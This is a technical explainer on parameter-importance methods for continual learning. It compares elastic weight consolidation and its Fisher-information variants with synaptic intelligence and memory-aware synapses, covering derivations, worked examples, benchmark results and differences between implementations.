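# Online parameter-importance estimates: synaptic intelligence, memory-aware synapses and how they compare with the Fisher information

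## Why weights are given importance scores, and how the Fisher information supplies them

Continual learning means training one neural network on several tasks in sequence, without access to the data from earlier tasks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units. Ordinary training on a new task moves those weights towards values that lower the new task's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), regardless of the effect on the old task. Accuracy on the old task can fall quickly, sometimes to chance. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

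"Catastrophic forgetting" has a second meaning, and Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, warn readers not to confuse the two. In a Hopfield network, an older model of associative memory, the term means the loss of every stored memory at once when the network exceeds its capacity. Letting old memories fade prevents this loss, but in the networks discussed here that fading is the problem.

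One remedy is to keep old examples and mix them into later training, but storage grows with the number of tasks, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the data. Importance scores are for cases where no old data survives. They rest on the idea that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably lies close to the one already found for the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argued this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and built elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on it. EWC is still widely used. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, finds it as a baseline in a large proportion of continual-learning studies, and Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, list recent applications to instruction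 tuning and object detection.

### The common recipe

Train the network on task A. Give each weight an importance, a non-negative number that says how strongly later training should hold it in place. Store the weight's current value as its anchor. Then, on task B, minimise the new loss plus a quadratic penalty:

$$\tilde L_B(\theta) \;=\; L_B(\theta) \;+\; c\sum_i \Omega_i\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\bigr)^2$$

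Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\theta_i$ is one weight, $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its anchor. The penalty strength is $c$, and a larger $c$ favors retaining task A over learning task B. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, puts the three main methods into this form; they differ in how they compute $\Omega_i$. Some papers write $\lambda$ or $\lambda/2$ for $c$, so a strength from one paper needs conversion before it is used in another.

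Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. A case with a single weight shows how the spring works. Suppose task B alone would put the weight at $b$, with a loss of $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-b)^2$ around that point, and the anchor is $a$. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$\theta=\frac{h\,b+2c\,\Omega\,a}{h+2c\,\Omega}$$

which is a weighted average of the two positions. A weight with zero importance goes all the way to $b$, and one with very large importance stays at $a$. Only the product $c\,\Omega$ enters, so multiplying every importance by ten and dividing $c$ by ten changes nothing. What an importance estimate has to get right is the proportions between weights.

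The relative sizes of the importance scores matter a good deal. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave all weights the same importance, performance on task A degraded much less than it did without a penalty, but the network could no longer learn task B properly. The penalty held back every weight, including those not needed for task A.

### EWC in four steps

EWC takes its importance from Bayesian statistics, which treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution that each new dataset updates. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the derivation most cleanly. Write $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the data of the two tasks. Bayes' rule gives

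$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B\mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. (The original paper has $\log p(D_B)$ there, a harmless error that Huszár corrects.) Task A therefore affects training only through the middle term, the posterior after task A, which is the distribution over weights given $D_A$. If we could keep that posterior exactly, we would not need the old data.

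For a real network nobody can, so the second step approximates it. Training on task A ended at $\theta^*_A$, taken to be a minimum of $-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)$. The slope there is zero, and the first term of interest in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)+\text{constant}$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function curves upwards around its minimum. A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, so this step replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$ whose precision (the inverse of its covariance) is $H$. This is called the Laplace approximation. If a weight has high precision, the old data restrict it to a narrow range of values.

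The number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights, which is far too many to store. The third step replaces the Hessian with $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and drops the contribution of the prior. Huszár states that this step requires the network to predict task A almost perfectly. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of $F$, one number $F_i$ per weight, so it ignores how a change in one weight could compensate for a change in another.

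Finally, a tunable constant $\lambda$ takes the place of $N_A$:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\bigl(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\bigr)^2$$

This is the common recipe with $\Omega_i=F_i$ and $c=\lambda/2$. The derivation covers two tasks. Huszár shows that from the third task onwards it leads to a single penalty anchored at the latest weights, rather than one penalty per task.

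### The Fisher, the empirical Fisher and the Hessian

The diagonal Fisher for weight $i$ is

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]\quad\text{at }\theta=\theta^*_A$$

A weight's Fisher information can be estimated by drawing an input $x$ from the old task and a label $y$ from the network's predicted probabilities for $x$, squaring the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weight, and averaging over many such draws. In classification, the average over labels can also be computed exactly by summing the squared gradients for all classes, each weighted by that class's probability. A weight scores low when small changes to it barely change the predicted probabilities.

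The empirical Fisher uses the label $y_n$ that the dataset gives for each input $x_n$:

$$\tilde F_i=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}$$

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that the labels in $\tilde F$ come from the data and not from the model, so more examples do not in general bring $\tilde F$ closer to $F$. $\tilde F$ is therefore not a sampled version of $F$, though it looks like one. The terminology adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the quantity that machine-learning papers call the Fisher.

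The Fisher and the empirical Fisher can differ widely in a two-class classifier with a single logit (the raw score before it becomes a probability). Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With respect to the logit, the Fisher is $p(1-p)$, which is also the second derivative of the loss, and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$ these are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the empirical Fisher underestimates the curvature by a factor of 99.

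In a deep network the match is not automatic. For a classifier with logits $z_k$, the Hessian of the average loss is

$$H=F+\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_n\sum_k r_{n,k}\,\nabla^2_\theta z_k(x_n)$$

where $r_{n,k}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ on example $n$, minus one if $k$ is the correct class. The Fisher equals the Hessian when the second term vanishes, and that can happen in two ways. Either the network fits every example perfectly, so that each $r_{n,k}$ is zero, or the real labels follow the network's predicted probabilities, so that the errors cancel on average over enough data.

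The empirical Fisher doesn't become more accurate when a model fits its data perfectly, because it averages squared terms in the prediction errors and shrinks to zero with them. The problem is especially clear in least-squares regression, where the Hessian doesn't change as the errors shrink. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only if the model can represent the real label distribution and has enough data for its capacity. They consider this unlikely for the oversized networks in common use. The true Fisher also shrinks as a classifier becomes confident, though more slowly, and Liu and Chang attribute much of EWC's poor performance to vanishing gradients of this kind.

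It is often unclear which version of the Fisher information a given "EWC" result uses. The original paper did not specify how the Fisher was calculated. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, later heard that it was the true Fisher, but the formula they give for it uses only the label that the network rates most probable, which is neither the full average nor a random draw. The popular software libraries Avalanche and PyCIL depart further from the definition. They add up the gradients of a batch of examples under the dataset's labels and square the total, so gradients of opposite sign cancel before the squaring. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, reminds readers that these estimators are not interchangeable.

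### Test settings, benchmarks and measures

A method's score depends heavily on what the network knows at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three settings. In the task-incremental setting, the tester names the task, so the network can have a separate output layer for each one. In the domain-incremental setting, the tester doesn't name the task, but all tasks share the same labels. In the class-incremental setting, the network must tell apart all the classes it has seen so far.

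Their results on Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits in MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, show how much accuracy differs between the settings. In the table, SI is synaptic intelligence, an importance score that accumulates during training. The figures are average accuracy, which is the mean test accuracy (in per cent) over all tasks after training on the last one.

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
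|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no penalty | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| All tasks' data together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

A network that recognises the last two digits and gets the other eight wrong scores 20 per cent, so the penalties did nothing to prevent forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Claims that importance scores work usually mean that they work when the task identity is given. Even the good EWC result needed a penalty strength several orders of magnitude above the usual range. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute this to how easy it is to tell two digits apart, which leaves tiny gradients at the end of training and therefore a tiny Fisher.

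In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels of its images with its own fixed random permutation. It fits the domain-incremental setting most naturally, and in that setting EWC reached 94.3 per cent accuracy over ten tasks, compared with 78.5 per cent without a penalty. Split CIFAR-10/100 uses small colour photographs. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, trained a convolutional network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then on five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each task.

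A network that forgets old tasks can have the same average accuracy as one that never learned the later tasks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) therefore introduced two more measures in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on an old task from its previous best, averaged over the old tasks. Intransigence is the inability to learn new tasks, and too strong a penalty causes it.

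The way the Fisher is computed affected accuracy in these tests, though less than the choice of setting did. On Split CIFAR-10, with five two-class tasks in the task-incremental setting, van de Ven tuned the penalty strength separately for each version and averaged 30 runs. The exact Fisher gave 84.9 per cent accuracy, one sampled label per example 83.8, the empirical Fisher 83.3 and the batched shortcut 83.4. Training without a penalty gave 69.5. The standard errors were around 0.7 points on each EWC figure, so the advantage of the exact version is plausible but not large. The best penalty strength varied much more between versions. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a strength orders of magnitude higher than the exact version did, so a strength copied from another paper may be useless.

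EWC's early results are now mostly of historical interest. By 2016, other methods had worked reasonably well on at most two pixel permutations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used EWC on well over two, with only a modest increase in error. They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in alternation. On a scale where ten means human level at every game, ordinary training stayed below one. EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks.

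### Why researchers looked for other scores

Zenke and colleagues proposed SI in response to two objections to EWC. EWC needs a separate pass over the data at the end of each task, and the exact diagonal Fisher needs a gradient for every possible label, so the computation grows linearly with the number of outputs. The second objection applies only to the exact Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues note that sampling one label from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. The extra pass can also be short. In van de Ven's Split CIFAR-10 runs, EWC with an exact Fisher computed from 500 examples took 668 seconds in total, compared with 627 for training with no protection, and lost almost no accuracy. However, the pass requires the old data to be available after training, whereas a score gathered during training reuses gradients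 that the optimiser already computes.

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, objected to the reliance on labels and on the loss. They wanted to update importance using whatever unlabelled data a deployed network receives, so that the network protects the skills it uses. They also argued that gradients of the loss are a poor basis for a score because they are close to zero at a minimum. In their comparison, they list EWC as unable to use unlabelled data. This is true of the empirical Fisher, but the Fisher as defined above draws its labels from the model's predicted probability distribution. A network that outputs an embedding, a vector of features without class probabilities, doesn't supply that distribution unless the user adds a probability model. Aljundi and colleagues tested such a network.

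## Computing importance during training: synaptic intelligence

Synaptic intelligence (SI) scores each weight by the share of the loss decrease that its own changes produced during training, so a weight that changed without affecting task A's loss scores low. *Improved multitask learning through synaptic intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017), the preprint of the SI paper, computes this score from the gradient and the weight update, which every training step already produces. When training on task A ends, only a division remains, and it can be done without revisiting task A's data.

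### Splitting the loss decrease between weights

Let $g_i=\partial L/\partial\theta_i$ be the gradient for weight $i$, and let one training step change that weight by a small amount $\delta_i$. To first order, the loss changes by

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one weight. If a weight's gradient is 3 and the step lowers the weight by 0.01, its term is −0.03, so this weight's movement took about 0.03 off the loss. Adding up all the steps from time 0 to time $T$, and letting the steps become very small, gives a path integral:

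$$L(\theta(0))-L(\theta(T))=\sum_i\omega_i,\qquad \omega_i=-\int_0^T g_i(\theta(t))\,\theta_i'(t)\,dt$$

The number $\omega_i$ is the weight's contribution. The minus sign makes it positive when the weight's movement lowered the loss overall.

The total depends only on where training started and ended, but the split between weights also depends on the route. For example, if the loss is $-ab$ and both weights go from 0 to 1, the loss falls by 1. If $a$ moves first, its gradient is zero because $b$ is still zero, so $b$ gets all the credit. The reverse happens if $b$ moves first. SI uses whatever route the optimiser took.

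In a real network, much of what enters the sum cancels out. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA* (short for loss change allocation), computed the same split for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the gradient over the whole training set. Among weights that had any effect, the share whose movement lowered the loss in an average step ranged from 50.2 per cent for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 57.8 per cent for a fully connected one on MNIST. Most weights alternated between lowering and raising the loss about equally often. A weight's contribution is therefore what remains after many gains and losses, and a small error that always has the same sign can grow large relative to it.

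Researchers have since used the split for purposes other than protecting weights. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to find which weights cause forgetting. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) modifies it to follow the loss on individual examples and split that loss along chosen directions in weight space instead of along single weights.

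### The algorithm

Before the first task, set the running sum $\omega_i$ and the importance $\Omega_i$ to zero for every weight, and store the weight's initial value. Then:

1. At each training step, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the current task's loss on a small batch, leaving out the penalty.
2. Let the optimiser update the weight, and record the change $\delta_i$ (new value minus old value).
3. Subtract $g_i\,\delta_i$ from the running sum $\omega_i$.
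4. When the task ends, compute the displacement $\Delta_i$, which is the weight's current value minus its value when the task began.
5. Replace a negative running sum with zero, divide by the squared displacement plus the damping term $\xi$, and add the result to the importance:
$$\Omega_i\;\leftarrow\;\Omega_i+\frac{\max(0,\omega_i)}{\Delta_i^2+\xi}$$
6. Store the current weight as the new anchor, reset $\omega_i$ to zero, and train on the next task with the quadratic penalty.

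The damping term $\xi$ keeps the division finite when a weight has barely moved, but it also affects the scores of weights that moved further. With $\xi=0.1$, it exceeds the squared displacement of every weight that moved less than about 0.32, and weights that moved much less than that have scores close to $\omega_i/\xi$.

Zenke and colleagues don't mention the clipping at zero in step 5 in their SI paper. Benzing needed it to reproduce the published results, and found a similar operation in the code they released. Without clipping, a negative importance would turn the penalty into a reward for moving a weight away from its anchor. Negative sums occur because, from the second task onwards, the penalty can push a weight in a direction that increases the current task's loss.

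Implementations differ on when to clip. According to Benzing, the released code seems to clip the accumulated importance after adding the new task's score, whereas Benzing clips each task's score before adding it. If a weight scores 3 on the first task and −1 on the second, clipping each score gives an importance of 3, while clipping the total gives 2, so the second task removes some of the first task's protection.

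They also differ on the update in step 2. Benzing multiplies the task gradient by the optimiser's actual update, which includes the effect of the penalty. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead compute the update that the optimiser would have made on the task loss alone, without applying it. They saw no noticeable difference between this variant and one that uses the full loss. Their printed formula divides by the displacement instead of its square, which would give a negative score to any helpful weight that decreased during training, so the squared form is the one to copy.

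Ehret and colleagues count four extra numbers that SI stores per weight: the importance, the anchor, the running sum and a temporary copy of the weight from before the current step. The anchor is also the starting value for the displacement. If the user re-initialises the network between tasks, as Benzing usually does, SI must store the starting value separately as a fifth number. For a network with 5.6 million weights, four 32-bit numbers per weight take up about 90 megabytes. EWC with a single penalty stores two numbers per weight. During training, SI also performs a few extra arithmetic operations per weight at each step.

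### Why SI divides by the squared displacement

A contribution is an amount of loss, but the penalty needs a coefficient that says how fast the loss rises as a weight moves away from its anchor. To get one, Zenke and colleagues replace the old task's loss with a surrogate loss, a simple quadratic function that stands in for the real one once the data are gone. Three properties fix its shape:

- its minimum lies at the weights where training ended;
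- the distance from the starting point to that minimum is the distance the weights really moved;
- the drop in loss over that distance is the drop that really occurred.

For a single weight that ended at $\theta^*$, a quadratic with its minimum there has the form $\Omega\,(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, up to a constant. At the starting point, a distance $\Delta$ away, the quadratic must exceed its minimum by the contribution $\omega$. So $\Omega\,\Delta^2=\omega$, which gives $\Omega=\omega/\Delta^2$, the formula in step 5 without the damping term. With several weights, SI sums one such quadratic per weight.

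The division gives the penalty the same units as the loss, so the penalty strength $c$ has no units. Zenke and colleagues report that this greatly reduces how much $c$ needs to be tuned. If the contributions were exact, $c=1$ would give the old and new tasks equal weight. In practice the running sums are too large, so $c$ usually has to be less than 1.

Dividing by the squared displacement also makes the scores adjust correctly when the weights are rescaled. Lan and colleagues point out that doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in the next can leave the loss unchanged (a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through). The Fisher values still change, which Lan and colleagues consider a drawback for measuring learning. The coefficients of a penalty, however, should change. If a weight and all its movements double, a given rise in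 loss corresponds to twice the movement, so the coefficient has to fall to a quarter. SI's contributions stay the same under this rescaling while the squared displacements quadruple, so its importance also falls to a quarter.

The surrogate's curvature can differ substantially from the loss's curvature at the minimum. Suppose the loss is $\theta^4$ and training moves the weight from 1 to 0. The loss falls by 1 over a distance of 1, so SI's importance is 1 and the surrogate is $\theta^2$. The loss's second derivative at zero is zero, so a method that uses only the curvature there would leave the weight unprotected, even though moving it back to 1 would undo everything the network had learned. Zenke and Laborieux make the same criticism of EWC, that the Fisher describes a single point and carries no information about the wider loss landscape. SI does carry some, but only about the stretch that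 training crossed, and the next task may push the weight the other way.

### What SI computes on a quadratic loss

Zenke and colleagues worked out exactly what SI measures when the loss is a quadratic bowl, $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, and training follows the full gradient in very small steps. Here $H$ is the Hessian. It has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors $v_k$, along which the bowl curves independently, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the curvature along each one. Write $s_k$ for the distance from the minimum to the starting point in direction $k$, and $v_{k,i}$ for the entry of $v_k$ that belongs to weight $i$. Then each weight's contribution is a sum over all pairs of directions:

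$$\omega_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\frac{\lambda_j\lambda_k}{\lambda_j+\lambda_k}\,(s_j\,v_{j,i})(s_k\,v_{k,i})$$

The formula no longer depends on the learning rate, but it still depends on the starting point. In general, it combines the curvatures of several directions and does not reduce to the weight's own curvature $H_{ii}$. Zenke and colleagues identify three cases in which it does, up to a scale factor.

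If the Hessian is diagonal, each weight affects the loss independently of the others. The eigenvectors then line up with the weights, and the formula becomes

$$\omega_i=\tfrac12 H_{ii}\,d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ travels. The paper's equation 13 leaves out the factor of one half, although its equation 11, the general formula above, implies it. A check on the total confirms the half: the loss at the start is $\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}d_i^2$, and the contributions must add up to that amount. Dividing by the squared displacement gives $\Omega_i=\tfrac12 H_{ii}$, not $H_{ii}$ as the paper states. This is the right coefficient for the penalty, because $\tfrac12 H_{ii}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$ is exactly the loss that the penalty replaces when $c=1$.

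The second case is a Hessian of rank one, so the loss curves in only one direction and is flat in all others. Zenke and colleagues regard low rank as the interesting case for continual learning because the flat directions leave room for new tasks. Here $\omega_i=\tfrac12 s_1^2H_{ii}$, where $s_1$ is the distance along the curved direction, so the contributions are proportional to the Hessian's diagonal entries. They add that normalising the contributions yields the diagonal of the Hessian. That would be true if SI divided every contribution by $s_1^2$, but it divides each one by that weight's own squared displacement.

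Dividing by the squared displacement can hide differences in curvature between weights. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(2a+b)^2$ and training starts at $a=2$, $b=1$, then moves both weights to zero along a straight line. The curvatures for $a$ and $b$ are 4 and 1, and their contributions to the loss reduction are 10 and 2.5, which is the same ratio. The squared displacements are also 4 and 1, so dividing by them gives both weights an importance of 2.5. A damping term much larger than the squared displacements would preserve the 4:1 ratio.

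The third case averages over random starting points. If the distances $s_k$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average contribution is $\tfrac12\sigma^2H_{ii}$. Provided the loss curves at least a little in every direction, the average squared displacement is $\sigma^2$, and dividing the average contribution by it gives $\tfrac12H_{ii}$ again. But a network trains from one starting point, and this result, which holds on average, may not hold for a single run.

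### A worked example with finite steps

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(4a^2+b^2)$ and training starts at $a=1$, $b=2$. The initial loss is 4, and each weight accounts for 2 of it. Weight $a$ contributes this much because the loss is steeper in $a$, and $b$ does because it travels further. Dividing by squared displacement separates these two causes.

| | Weight $a$ | Weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 4 | 1 |
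| Displacement (absolute value) | 1 | 2 |
| Exact contribution | 2 | 2 |
| Exact contribution divided by squared displacement | 2 | 0.5 |
| Running sum with gradient steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| Running sum divided by squared displacement | 2.5 | 0.53 |

With very small steps, the importances come out at exactly half of each curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, both running sums are too large. In the first step, the gradient for $a$ is 4 and the update is −0.4, so SI records a decrease of 1.6. The real decrease is 1.28, because the slope becomes gentler as the weight moves and SI uses the slope from the start of the step. For a weight with curvature $h$ that travels a distance $d$ with learning rate $\eta$, the terms form a geometric series, and the running sum is

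$$\omega=\frac{h\,d^2}{2-\eta h}$$

instead of $\tfrac12hd^2$. The error grows with the curvature: 25 per cent for $a$ and about 5 per cent for $b$. The ratio between the two importances is therefore 4.75 instead of 4. If $\eta h$ reached 1, the running sum would be twice the real contribution.

Lan and colleagues found that the first-order sum is often inaccurate in real networks for this reason. They instead average the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step with weights of 1, 4 and 1 (Simpson's rule), and shorten the intervals until the accumulated error is below 1 per cent of the change in loss. Simpson's rule is exact on a quadratic loss, but it needs extra gradients over the whole training set, so it is far too slow for a score that is supposed to add almost no computation.

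Small batches add another error because the gradient in SI's sum comes from the same batch that determined the update, so noise in that batch raises the sum. In the slides for their 2017 conference talk, Zenke and colleagues compared the summed contributions with the actual loss decrease in a network of 5.6 million weights. The ratio varied with batch size, and they suggested a multiplicative correction. However, a single factor for the whole network cannot correct the weights' importance relative to one another. Benzing later measured a noise term several times larger than the rest of the sum.

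### The original experiments

The 2017 experiments all used small image classifiers trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Zenke and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty.

The Split MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and a separate output layer for each pair of digits. They trained on each task for ten epochs (passes through the data), with batches of 64 images, a penalty strength of 1 and a damping term of 0.001. After all five tasks, accuracy on the first two, averaged over ten runs, had fallen to chance (50 per cent) without a penalty but only slightly with SI. The networks without a penalty forgot more here than in van de Ven and Tolias's later tests, where sequential training averaged 87.2 per cent in the task-incremental setting, so the size of SI's advantage depends on the training details as well as the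 benchmark.

For permuted MNIST, Zenke and colleagues used a larger network, with two hidden layers of 2,000 units. They also changed the constants, setting both the damping term and the penalty strength to 0.1 after a coarse search on held-out data. They trained for 20 epochs per task with batches of 256. Accuracy on the first task stayed high while the network learned nine more, and the final network did only slightly worse than one trained on all ten tasks together. They describe the results as comparable to EWC's, but they took the EWC data points from a graph by Kirkpatrick and colleagues rather than running EWC themselves. When Benzing reran SI in nearly the same setting, accuracy averaged 97.2 per cent over the ten tasks. Benzing attributes much lower figures published by other researchers to different image pre-processing, an unusually small learning rate and a slightly smaller network.

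The slides also show that the importances from different tasks were less strongly correlated in the hidden layers with the penalty than without it. This suggests that different tasks came to rely on different weights.

Zenke and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two dense layers on five of CIFAR-10's classes and then on the other five, for 60 epochs each. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the network did much better on the first half than one trained without the penalty. It also did about 4.5 percentage points better on the second half, where forgetting plays no role, and this gain persisted for penalty strengths between 0.1 and 10. They interpret the gain as better transfer from the first half to the second. However, a penalty that holds weights near a good starting point also limits overfitting, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

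The longer test was Split CIFAR-10/100. Without a penalty, accuracy was lower for older tasks. With SI, accuracy was similar across tasks, and it was higher than without a penalty on every task except the last. Benzing's rerun, which re-initialised the weights after each task, averaged 74.4 per cent over the six tasks.

### What makes the rule local, and what it says about the brain

"Synaptic" refers to synapses, the connections between nerve cells. An artificial weight is a single number, but a biological synapse has molecular machinery that can record some of its own history. SI borrows this idea by giving each weight a few additional state variables. Zenke Lab's blog post *Role of complex synapses in continual learning* puts the total at three or four per synapse, depending on how one counts, and argues that this is not unreasonable given the chemical complexity of real synapses.

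The rule is local because each weight's score uses only that weight's gradient, its update and its stored values. No weight needs to know what any other weight is doing. Zenke and Laborieux simplify the rule further. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the update is $-\eta g_i$, so the contribution becomes

$$\omega_i=\eta\int_0^T g_i(\theta(t))^2\,dt$$

The sum of a synapse's own squared changes in strength could then serve as an estimate of its contribution, up to a constant factor. This shortcut is not exact for Adam, which the original experiments used, because Adam's updates are not proportional to the current gradient.

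Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to imagine how a real synapse could compute the Fisher information. Their argument is strongest against the separate phase that EWC needs at the end of each task and against the true Fisher's use of labels drawn from the model's predictions. It is weaker against the empirical Fisher, since squaring a gradient takes no more information than multiplying it by an update. Zenke and colleagues also note that, on a quadratic loss, the empirical Fisher is zero at the minimum, while SI's sum still reflects the curvature. Strictly, the empirical Fisher is zero there only if every example's gradient is zero, not just the average.

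Two parts of SI are not local. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, combines information from many layers for each weight, and the blog post acknowledges that nobody knows how such a signal would reach a synapse deep in a brain. SI also needs a signal, sent to all weights at once when a task ends, so that they store their anchors and reset their sums. Zenke and Laborieux call this dependence on task boundaries a critical drawback, because in real life one situation often changes gradually into the next.

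Zenke and colleagues draw loose parallels between their model and biology, but do not claim that real synapses behave like those in the model. They cite, for example, experiments in which a recent change at a synapse fades within hours unless particular chemical factors make it permanent. Zenke and Laborieux go somewhat further. They think brains probably protect memories through metaplasticity, a change in how easily a synapse can change, and they present SI as evidence that a purely synaptic calculation can support this in a deep network.

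Other models of metaplasticity do not need task boundaries. In the Cascade model, which Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2005, a synapse is either weak or strong, and each state has a series of deeper levels. Repeated strengthening moves a strong synapse to a deeper level, where later events are less likely to weaken it. Laborieux and colleagues adapted the idea in *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*. Their networks compute with weights of +1 or −1, each set by the sign of a hidden real number. The further that number is from zero, the more the training rule shrinks any update that would push it back toward zero. After six permuted MNIST tasks, accuracy was similar to EWC's, although the rule received no signal when the task changed. Whether the same principle works for non-binary weights remains an open question.

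*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* connects metaplasticity with the hypothesis that a synapse tracks the uncertainty in its own strength and changes more slowly when that uncertainty is small. This hypothesis is close to EWC's Bayesian reasoning, and it predicts some of the changes that experimenters have measured in neurons. SI has no comparable support yet. Zenke and Laborieux say that models like SI still have to produce testable predictions, and that several known effects, including reconsolidation (the renewed stabilising of a memory after recall), have no apparent counterpart in these models.

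## Computing importance from outputs on unlabelled data: memory-aware synapses

SI has to record the training run as it happens, so it cannot score the weights of a network that someone else has already trained. Memory-aware synapses (MAS) needs only the trained network and some inputs. It scores each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that weight, averaged over the inputs. Aljundi and colleagues designed MAS with deployed networks in mind. For example, a surveillance camera always films under the same viewing conditions, so its network can forget how to handle other conditions and use the spare capacity for new tasks.

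### From a change in a weight to a change in the output

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$. If each weight changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the output changes, to first order, by

$$f(x;\theta+\delta)-f(x;\theta)\approx\sum_i g_i(x)\,\delta_i,\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

SI uses the same expansion for the loss and adds it up along the training path. MAS uses it for the output, at the weights where training ended. If all weights changed by the same small amount, the weight with the largest gradient would alter the output most. The importance is therefore the size of the gradient, averaged over $N$ inputs:

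$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert g_i(x_k)\rVert$$

In a network with several outputs, each weight has one gradient per output, so $g_i$ is a vector and the double bars stand for its length. If raising a weight by 0.01 moves one output by 0.03 and another by −0.04, the gradient is (3, −4) and the weight's score on that input is 5.

Without the absolute-value bars, an input on which the weight raises the output would cancel one on which it lowers the output. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) omits the bars from both its formulas for MAS, so code that followed those formulas literally could give an influential weight a zero or negative score.

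The expansion supports ranking weights by their gradients, but not this particular coefficient. In the expansion, changing a single weight by $\delta$ changes the output by $g\delta$. A quadratic penalty that matched the square of that change, $g^2\delta^2$, would use the average of $g^2$, whereas MAS uses the average of $|g|$. If one weight has three times the gradient of another, MAS protects it three times as strongly, while the squared version would protect it nine times as strongly. Benzing calls the argument for MAS heuristic and found that MAS scores come close to the square root of the Fisher.

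### The squared-norm shortcut

The vector form needs a separate backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) for every output. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 passes per input. Aljundi and colleagues avoid this by first reducing the output to one number, its squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of all outputs. One backward pass then gives a score for every weight:

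$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\,2\sum_m f_m(x_k)\,\frac{\partial f_m(x_k)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th output. The shortcut multiplies each output's gradient by the output itself and adds the results, so large outputs count for more, and terms of opposite sign can cancel within a single input. If the outputs are (4, 3) and the gradient is (3, −4) as before, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0. The weight scores 0 instead of 5 because a small change to it turns the output vector without changing its length.

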